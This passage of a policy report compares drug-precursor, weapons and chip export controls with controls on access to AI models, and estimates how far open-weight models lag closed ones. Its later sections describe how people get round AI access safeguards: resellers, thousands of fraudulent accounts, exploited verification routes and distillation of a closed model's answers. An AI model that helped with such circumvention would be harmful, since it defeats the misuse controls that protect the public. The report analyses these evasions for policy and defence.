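Some traffickers may also have lost little by dropping Quaaludes, since Haislip thought they were already flying cocaine to the United States. Estimated American cocaine consumption grew by about 40% between 1981 and 1984. Cocaine was spreading anyway, but the end of the methaqualone trade may have freed some planes and pilots to carry it.

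Haislip is the main source for the account of his own success, and he told Frontline that the DEA had beaten the traffickers. The hospital figures support much of his account. However, the National Narcotics Intelligence Consumers Committee reported that some countries still held large stocks of powder in 1984 and that illegal American laboratories remained a significant source. Illicit producers in South Africa and India kept making the drug for other markets. The closures probably caused most of the American decline, but the drug was already becoming less popular.

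### Why the same method failed with ephedrine

Few companies made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine either, so the DEA expected the approach that had worked against methaqualone to work against methamphetamine too. The main difference was that the lawful trade in these chemicals was much larger. Hungary could stop making methaqualone without depriving any Hungarian patients, but millions of people used cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, so governments had to let the ephedrine factories keep running.

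Companies with a lawful trade in the chemicals also lobbied against controls. Haislip told Frontline that he agreed to exempt tablets from the 1989 law because medicine manufacturers objected and he did not want to lose the whole bill. He later called this a mistake. When the DEA tried to regulate pseudoephedrine tablets in 1996, Congress delayed the rule for a year, which gave traffickers time to prepare.

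Finding the suppliers was harder too. When ephedrine powder began crossing the border from Mexico in the early 1990s, the DEA suspected China and Germany, but German investigators found nothing. In March 1994 a customs officer in Dallas opened containers on a flight from Switzerland and found 3.4 tonnes of ephedrine bound for Mexico City. The investigation that followed showed that brokers had sent 70 tonnes to Mexico, with India and the Czech Republic among the main sources.

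Diplomacy then closed off those sources, and Haislip says deaths and injuries fell again. But traffickers turned to tablets, then to Canada, and then to new suppliers in Asia. Each closure helped for a while, as the company closures of 1995 and 2007 did.

### Chipmaking machines

Supply is even more concentrated for the most advanced chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. ASML spent about two decades developing them, and they depend on parts that few companies can make, such as mirrors from the German firm Zeiss.

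The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019. The United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some less advanced machines.

In the model, s is very large here and rebuilding is very slow. China has no other seller to buy from, so its chipmakers have had to use older machines. By 2023, SMIC, the largest of them, was using these machines to make fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei. The older machines need more printing steps for each chip, which raises costs and makes defects more likely.

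Controls on machines are weaker than controls on chemicals in one respect, because a drug producer uses up its precursor and must keep buying, while a chipmaker can run a machine for many years. Chinese companies bought so many older machines before the rules tightened further that China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. But the machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so governments can still make them less useful by restricting service.

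### The Khan network and the market for parts

A technology can look as if only a few organisations control it even when many firms make its parts. In the 1970s very few organisations could build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. One was Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, took centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers back to Pakistan.

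Pakistan bought parts and materials for uranium enrichment from many companies, mostly in Europe, rather than buying a complete plant. Export rules at the time covered whole centrifuges better than their components. From the late 1980s, A. Q. Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and its owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

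The controls still slowed these programs. Pakistan took roughly a decade to become capable of building a bomb, even with stolen designs. Libya never got an enrichment plant working. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying Malaysian-made parts, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program.

Officials assessing supply concentration should count the makers of each important part as well as the makers of the finished machine. By this measure, the supply of EUV machines is more concentrated than the supply of centrifuges was, because several key parts of EUV machines also come from only one or two companies. But in either case, people can take knowledge out of a company. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the right kind of light but had not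 yet made working chips.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Suppliers | Substitutes | Rebuilding time | Supplier cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone, 1981–84 | Factories in a few countries | Poor for traffickers, good for users | US market never recovered | Quick from Hungary, slow from China | Emergencies fell 76% |
| Methamphetamine company closures, 1995 and 2007 | One large diverter each time | Other ephedrine sellers; later P2P | Months to two years on most measures | Not needed; authorities acted directly | Large but mostly temporary fall in harm |
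| US cold medicine limits, 2004–06 | Thousands of shops | Mexican methamphetamine | Very short | Shops mostly complied | Fewer laboratories, no clear fall in use |
| US permanganate rule, 2006 | Few large makers | Apparently poor | At least seven years, if the rule caused the shortage | Good | Cocaine use fell; cause disputed |
| Chinese fentanyl precursors, from 2023 | Many companies, mostly in one country | Many related chemicals | Over two years in most US regions | Uneven | Deaths fell; China's part uncertain |
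| Iraq's mustard gas precursor, 1984 | A few Western companies | A broker, then Iraq's own plants | About a year | Good, except for the broker | Brief dip at most |
| Uranium centrifuges, 1970s–2003 | Few for machines, many for parts | Machines built from separate parts | About a decade for Pakistan | Mixed | Pakistan succeeded, Libya failed |
| EUV machines, from 2019 | One | Older machines, at higher cost | More than seven years so far | Good, under US pressure | Chinese advanced chips scarcer and costlier |

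The hypothesis fits best when an input has either very many sellers or only one. Limits on thousands of shops did little to reduce drug use, while China has spent years trying to replace a machine that only one company sells.

The lasting decline in fentanyl deaths is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts only a short disruption because fentanyl's precursors have many possible makers and substitutes. Either something other than precursors explains much of the decline, or producers are finding new suppliers harder to use than the number of chemical companies suggests. Ephedrine is also hard to reconcile, because only a handful of factories made it, yet it was harder to control than the hypothesis predicts.

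### Seeing concentration in advance

People who fill in such a table already know how each case ended, so they may classify supply as concentrated because the control worked. In the methaqualone and ephedrine cases, officials learned how the market was structured by disrupting it. The DEA did not know that China was making methaqualone until barrels turned up in Colombia, and it learned of India's role in the ephedrine trade through a lucky search in Dallas.

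A fairer test would be to rate an input before a control begins. Officials could record how many producers can make it today, how many could do so within a year, and what the next-best source would cost. They could then compare the rating with how well the control worked.

### When the main supplier has other interests

A dominant supplier is an easy target only if its government wants to help. If the government doesn't, t stays near zero no matter how few factories there are. China kept exporting methaqualone for 20 months after its officials first discussed the problem with Haislip, and it acted only after the story became embarrassing.

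A country can also use its cooperation as a bargaining chip. In August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, China suspended drug-control cooperation with the United States. Peter Reuter told Domino Theory that fentanyl matters a great deal to the United States but very little to China. This gives China a reason to ask for something in return for its help, and to stop helping when relations worsen.

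Several smaller suppliers might occasionally be easier to deal with than a single powerful one. Hungary had less bargaining power than China and stopped supplying within days. The Netherlands has cooperated on chipmaking machines because it is an American ally, but the controls cost ASML sales, so keeping its cooperation also takes constant diplomacy.

### Controls that create new suppliers

In the model, s is fixed, but the more a control raises the price, the more people can earn by reducing s. Mexican methamphetamine producers improved a method that needed no ephedrine, and Iraq built its own precursor plants.

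A government that has lost access to an input may pay far more than the market price to avoid depending on foreign suppliers again. China is supporting its chipmaking equipment companies for this reason, and the export controls have brought customers to both these companies and Chinese chipmakers.

New capacity may also outlast the control. Once a country has paid for a factory and trained its engineers, it has little reason to close the factory when foreign sales resume. A control that causes a five-year delay may therefore leave s permanently lower, and the next control on the same input will have less effect.

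## How is access to AI models controlled, and how do people get around it?

The companies that make the strongest AI models keep them on their own servers and decide who may use them. People get around these controls by buying resold access, opening accounts with false details or switching to open-weight models. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The companies say little about what happens to the people they refuse or ban, so outsiders can't tell how much misuse the controls prevent.

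### The controls in late 2026

An AI access control is a rule or practice that limits who can use an AI model or the computing power behind it. Governments set the rules on chips, but most controls on the models themselves are company policies. These policies depend on closed weights, meaning the developer keeps the model's trained parameters private and customers send requests to the model over the internet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer with closed weights can monitor users, ban them, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses this control, because anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

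Some companies refuse to sell access to their models in entire countries. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company cites national security and warns that foreign governments could use American models' capabilities for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance.

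Identity checks are meant to stop people from misusing a model anonymously. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models in their own software. Forrester expected OpenAI to ask developers for government photo ID and to link each developer to one organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users, so an unidentified person could still use the models through a verified company.

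Cybersecurity needs finer access controls because defenders and attackers both want to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI restricts ordinary accounts and gives more access to people who can show they are defenders. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who offered more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies that apply must describe their planned use, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

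Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members of the trusted access program must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. Members who do not comply go back to standard access. In 2025 OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for biology, which gives vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version of GPT-5. In that field, OpenAI most wants to avoid helping anyone with biological weapons.

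Developers also limit the release of some models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to British and American government institutes so that they could test its capabilities and safeguards. A limited release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model.

| AI control | Closest counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Identification and logbooks at pharmacies | A verified organisation may have many unverified users |
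| Country and ownership bans | Export licences that depend on destination and buyer | Requests cross no customs border |
| Vetted access | Export licence with an end-user statement | The developer can watch the use and end it at once |
| Limited release | Sales only to licensed customers | Often temporary |
| Account monitoring | Suspicious-order reports and end-use checks | Covers the use itself, not just the sale |
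| Closed weights | Refusal to export production equipment | Copying a leaked model costs almost nothing |

Monitoring is the clearest advantage that AI developers have over chemical companies. A chemical company cannot track a drum after delivery, and end-use checks cover very few exports. An AI developer can screen every request, but it still has to guess the purpose, and a request that looks harmless alone may be one of tens of thousands from a coordinated group.

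AI companies coordinate less closely than the Australia Group's members do. Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, but developers seem to have no equivalent of the group's "no undercut" policy for customers whom another company has banned.

### Resold access and false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly used proxy services, businesses that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

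The method resembles straw purchasing of cold medicine, because each account can look ordinary. The 16 million exchanges averaged nearly 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use in a month or two. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its access routes for students and teachers, security researchers, and startups, and that it has since tightened verification for all three. Methamphetamine producers exploited the exemption of tablets from precursor controls in much the same way. When officials or companies make access easier for people they want to help, they also make it easier for anyone who can pass as one of them.

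A reseller in a permitted country can pass on model access much as a transshipment company passes on goods. It looks like an ordinary customer, and the developer may never learn who is behind it. Anthropic does not say where the proxy services were based, so we can't tell from its account which countries matter most. It does say that the services also used outside cloud platforms that offer Claude, so the developer's own checks cover only part of the route.

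### Copying a model through its answers

The Chinese companies were allegedly attempting distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. All three concentrated on what Claude did best, including coding, reasoning and using software tools.

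Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses and campaigns for chip controls. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to senior employees' public profiles. It also says it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch. None of the three companies had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported them.

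Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Its complaint about the false accounts is stronger than its complaint about distillation, because the accounts are hard to explain innocently.

It is unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it offers no measurement. As a rough guide, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in 2025 to transfer the reasoning skills of its R1 model to smaller models. By that standard, 13 million exchanges could have helped MiniMax a great deal, while 150,000 would have been a modest supplement for DeepSeek.

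Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on this scale takes advanced chips. But Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, so it also lets a company with few chips get more out of them.

A ban comes too late if a company has already collected a closed model's answers, because the company keeps them, as A. Q. Khan kept his centrifuge designs. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish the weights of many of their models, so evasion by a few companies can give everyone else a substitute for the closed model.

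### What attackers used in 2026

Three officials from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally made to test defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model. The resellers sold this access to customers who could not or did not want to buy it directly.

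In this report's terms, using resellers is evasion and using open models is displacement. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each. The numbers matter because better identity checks could hurt the resellers but would not stop an attacker from using a model they have already downloaded.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that dozens of groups were handing more decisions to AI and that even older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a model found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes of a very basic request.

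The NCSC saw no new weaknesses, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. In its view, the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Limiting access to the strongest models probably does little to prevent attacks like these, just as some precursor laws failed because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using.

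### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure the lag, set out by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, starts with an open model's score on a set of tests and finds the first closed model that scored at least as well:

Lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model scored 60. Open models therefore took 3.4 months to match a closed model's score of 51, but nobody could yet know how long they would take to reach 60.

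The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a series of earlier estimates for general ability. The best source on cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, is AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

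| Estimate | Capability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AISI | Cyber | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks than for general ability, though the tests and dates differ. It also depends on the kind of attack. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations,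 and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected network. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

There is no clear trend in the lag. AISI's figures show the cyber lag shrinking, while Epoch AI found that the general lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, where the worst misuse could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

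Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. In the earlier price model, s was the extra cost of the next-best source. Here s is negative in money terms, but the user gives up capability. If an open model can do the task, an attacker has little reason to risk using a false account with a closed one.

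Lawfare argues that open models are already so useful for hacking that nobody can keep these capabilities from malicious users any longer. This argument is convincing for routine attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out. Limits on the newest models can still give defenders several more months.

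Government oversight has a similar gap. The White House has a voluntary process for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but as of August 2026 it reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike closed models, open models cannot be withdrawn after release.

### What developers do not report

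No developer seems to have published figures on how many refused or banned users give up, come back under another name or move to a different model. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but that number, like a count of seized drug laboratories, can rise either because more people are being caught or because the same people keep returning.

Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people who were all doing equal harm. If 300 give up, 400 return with new accounts and 300 switch to an open model that lets them do half as much harm, the bans have prevented 45% of the harm. If 800 return and 200 switch, the bans have prevented 10%, though the developer would still report 1,000 bans.

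Some of the missing numbers would be easier to get than others. A developer could estimate how many people return by using payment details to link new accounts to old ones, as Anthropic did to connect DeepSeek's accounts. Tracking people who move to another closed model would require developers to compare records, which raises privacy problems. If someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, no developer has a record of its use.

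Figures on how access checks affect honest users are also missing. A security researcher without the right documents may lose access to a tool that attackers can replace with an open model. OpenAI could report how many members of its cyber program dropped to standard access after the September deadline, and how many later qualified again. Without such numbers, it is hard to say whether a stricter check mainly stops attackers or inconveniences defenders.

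## What does the record predict for AI access controls?

Identity checks and country bans will probably stop most casual misusers of AI models but few determined ones. Controls at the leading developers should keep a dangerous new capability away from most attackers for some months, until someone releases a comparable open-weight model. If countries apply different rules, some customers will move to providers with weaker rules, and governments that fear losing access will pay for their own supply.

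The percentages below are judgements drawn from the drug, weapons and chip cases, not statistical estimates.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on ordinary accounts mainly stop casual misusers | 85% | After a stricter check, organised groups' use of the model, including resold access, falls as steeply as casual misuse |
| Controls at a few developers buy time until comparable models are freely available | 80% | Misuse of a capability stays low for a year after a comparable open-weight model appears |
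| Uneven national rules move use to permissive providers | 70% | Most customers who lose access go without for a year, although another country offers a similar service |
| States respond by building their own supply | 90% for higher spending; 20% for a model from a third country that matches the best American and Chinese ones by 2030 | Spending on national AI programs grows no faster after a cut-off than before it |

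### Account checks and casual misusers

US limits on cold medicine closed many small methamphetamine laboratories, but organised groups recruited extra buyers or imported the drug. AI account checks have similar gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie, but *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found resellers still offering access for as little as 10% of the official price. Resellers can replace a banned account within hours. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

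Most of the customers are programmers, students and hobbyists, so the size of the trade shows that people get around the checks, but not how much misuse the checks fail to stop.

Stopping casual misusers may matter more for AI than it did for drugs. Home methamphetamine producers supplied a small part of the market, and their lack of skill kept their batches small. A capable model could give casual attackers the skill they lack, so an access check that deters only impulsive people might still prevent a serious attack.

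### How much a few months are worth

Suppose people using a new closed model for cyberattacks cause 1,000 units of harm a month. The developer introduces strict identity checks, which block the activity responsible for 600 of those units. At first, 30% of the blocked activity reappears through resellers and older open models, and it does half as much harm because most of the substitutes are weaker. After six months, somebody publishes an open-weight model about as good as the closed one. Now 80% of the blocked activity reappears, and it does 90% as much harm as it did originally.

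| | R | D | h | Net harm avoided each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 510 |
| Months 7–12 | 600 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 168 |

Over the year the checks avoid 4,068 units of harm, three-quarters of it in the first six months. A developer that looked only at its own model would report 7,200 units avoided. In the later months the checks could increase harm, because nobody monitors a model on an attacker's own machine and the attacker may use it more aggressively. If h rose to 1.3, the checks would add 24 units of harm a month.

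Defenders can prevent much more harm if they use the delay to fix weaknesses. If fixes made in the first six months halve the harm from every later attack, they prevent another 416 units of harm a month from month seven, which is more than the checks themselves prevent by then. Only fixes that would otherwise have come too late count as a benefit of the delay.

The policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It may last longest for the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test of the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent software weaknesses. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 on none. This was a single test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

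A short delay helps most where defenders can act quickly. Software companies can often fix a weakness in days or weeks, though their customers may take much longer to install the update. Building the capacity to make vaccines quickly takes years, so a delay of a few months would end before the defences were ready. Even that delay might be worth having, because a biological attack could kill so many people.

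### What happened when Washington cut off two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

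The think tank CEPA says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that some countries will turn to China. This fits the third prediction, but customers who are looking for another supplier may not move to one, and 19 days was too short for most businesses to switch.

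A permissive provider must also have the product to sell. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner discussed the claim that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with AI chips if the United States refused, and agreed with her interviewer that China could not make the chips. Displacement to another country is therefore more likely for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, than for large amounts of computing power.

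When a lawful business changes provider, the country that imposed the rule loses trade, but harm moves only if misusers switch too. The harm grows if their new provider monitors them less closely.

Satellite navigation is a good precedent for the fourth prediction. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Russia revive GLONASS, China build BeiDou, and even Europe, a US ally for decades, build Galileo.

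Governments are already spending heavily on AI. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into it since early 2024, and the EU hopes to raise €200 billion. These plans predate the June order, so they can't be a response to it, although earlier chip controls may have encouraged them. They also leave governments dependent on foreign partners. About 70% of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country can afford to run an open-weight model on its own computers, but keeping up with the leading developers costs billions of dollars and requires expertise that few countries have.

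### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Model weights spread more easily than any chemical. A drug laboratory has to keep reordering its precursor, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and the developer cannot recall them. A single leak can therefore undo a control on weights, whereas a chemical control would survive thousands of diverted shipments.

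The input needed for a given AI capability also keeps shrinking. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of precursor for each kilo of a drug. By contrast, if the computing power needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors in that world would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

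But running a large model still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips even at half a byte each. Most attackers would therefore have to rent a system, and the company renting it out could check who they were. This obstacle is temporary too. Toner notes that within a couple of years, a task can go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming laptop.

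A closed model is much easier to control than a chemical, because the developer can watch how customers use it and cut them off after the sale. Resellers and distillation weaken this advantage. CNAS (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways for rivals to catch up, along with espionage and getting more computing power.

AI controls can also take useful tools away from defenders. Police do not need ephedrine to fight the drug trade, but security teams use advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The formula for net harm omits this effect, so an evaluator should subtract from the control's benefit the harm that defenders would have prevented if they had kept their access.

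### Customer checks, nonproliferation and delay

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify their largest customers, as banks do. Anyone buying more than a set amount of computation would have to show who owns and runs the business. The cloud company would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to cut them off. Egan and Heim prefer this to selling chips abroad, because an exported chip cannot be taken back. They also prefer it to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which might push China to rely entirely on its own technology or on other suppliers.

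Egan and Heim take their warnings from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. Few banks complied with the reporting law until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split large projects in a similar way. They also warn that if the United States acts alone, some customers will move to countries with weaker rules.

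The drug record gives some support to Egan and Heim's proposal for checks on large cloud customers. In the review by Giommoni and colleagues, wholesale rules worked more often than retail ones, and these checks are much more like wholesale rules. The proposal would do little about misuse of smaller models, as Egan and Heim acknowledge.

Toner thinks limiting who can build the most advanced models is realistic because that takes enormous computing clusters. But keeping a fixed capability from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, becomes harder every year as the cost falls. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into models so that terrorists never get dangerous AI. She thinks enforcing this indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

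She would rather spend the time on better cybersecurity, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that restrictions block beneficial uses along with harmful ones and become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI.

Many defenders of delay agree with Toner more than they seem to. She supports holding back open releases for a while, and she admits that very fast progress could make the buffer too short to prevent a catastrophe. The strongest proposal for delay, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would track AI chips and keep advanced chip production in a small group of countries. Toner objects to controlling a fixed capability, which does not refute a plan that targets the most advanced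 AI. ASML's monopoly on the best chipmaking machines makes the plan more plausible, but the plan would need lasting cooperation between the United States and China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came without published criteria, so it is a poor template for such a power.

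The historical cases support using controls to delay access when defenders have a plan for the added time. They give much less support to using controls to deny access permanently. The control of methaqualone in the United States is the best example of a lasting success, but hardly any patients needed that drug by the end, whereas more than a billion people use AI.

### Other precedents in the AI debate

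Writers disagree about whether US controls on exporting strong encryption worked in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski say the policy failed because academics and programmers spread the knowledge freely, while *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts it as a success that slowed the spread to hostile states. Both could be right, since a control can cause a useful delay before it fails. Encryption is a close match for open-weight models because people can copy both at almost no cost. But the largest AI models need far more hardware than strong encryption, which could run on an ordinary computer.

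In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this the closest precedent for controlling a type of software. Security researchers objected that the wording covered their own defensive work, and in 2017 members exempted the sharing of information about software weaknesses and attacks. Rules on AI models that can hack will face the same problem of covering defensive work.

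Chemical weapons inspections are another popular model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that they work even when a weapons program is easy to hide. Syria is a serious counterexample, since inspectors missed munitions and equipment there for years. Nuclear controls have a better record, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that they were enormously expensive and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

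Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single control, and recommends several layers, including limits on access to models. Layers work best when they fail independently. Identity checks, country bans and account monitoring all fail together once an attacker downloads an equally good open model, so at least one layer, such as fixing software vulnerabilities faster, should not depend on restricting access.

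Supporters of enforcement can reply that governments have hardly tried to shut down the resellers. In *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. A crackdown might cause a shortage if a few suppliers provide most of the fraudulent accounts. If hundreds of small sellers obtain their own accounts, a crackdown will probably have as little effect as arresting individual buyers of cold medicine.

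### Measuring displacement

Drug researchers track price and purity together, and AI researchers could do the same with resold access. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, compared 49 resellers and found that the ten cheapest typically charged 94–98% less than the official price. These prices do not prove that access controls are useless, because resellers can undercut the developer by sharing subscriptions, using stolen payment cards, selling customers' data or substituting a cheaper model. The useful measure is how the price changes after a new restriction.

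The quality of resold access matters as much as its price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 24 models sold by three resellers failed an identity test. One model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found suspicious differences at seven of ten cheap resellers and two of ten others. Altered instructions or stored answers could also explain a difference, so a failed test does not prove that the seller swapped the model.

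Suppose a reseller charges $1 for access that officially costs $10, and sends half of the requests to the real model. The customer then pays $2 for $10 worth of genuine access, ignoring any value in the other answers. If a crackdown cuts the genuine share to a quarter, the effective price doubles to $4 while the advertised price stays at $1. Fentanyl buyers faced a similar hidden increase when purity fell without a drop in street prices.

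Regular testing would be cheap. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that caught all 155 model substitutions in its trials and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine services, at about $0.67 per test for GPT-6 Astra. Testing 49 resellers every month would cost about $400 a year, plus deposits and staff time. The tests need repeating because sellers change. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model within three weeks, seven had gained or lost a warning. Researchers should also record the final bill for a fixed set of requests, because five resellers reported thousands more units of text than the official service did for the same request, and at least one charged for the excess.

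A second measure would count the banned users who move to a competitor. Developers could find them with private set intersection, a technique Egan and Heim mention, which lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The count would be a minimum for displacement, because it would miss anyone who switched to a downloaded model.

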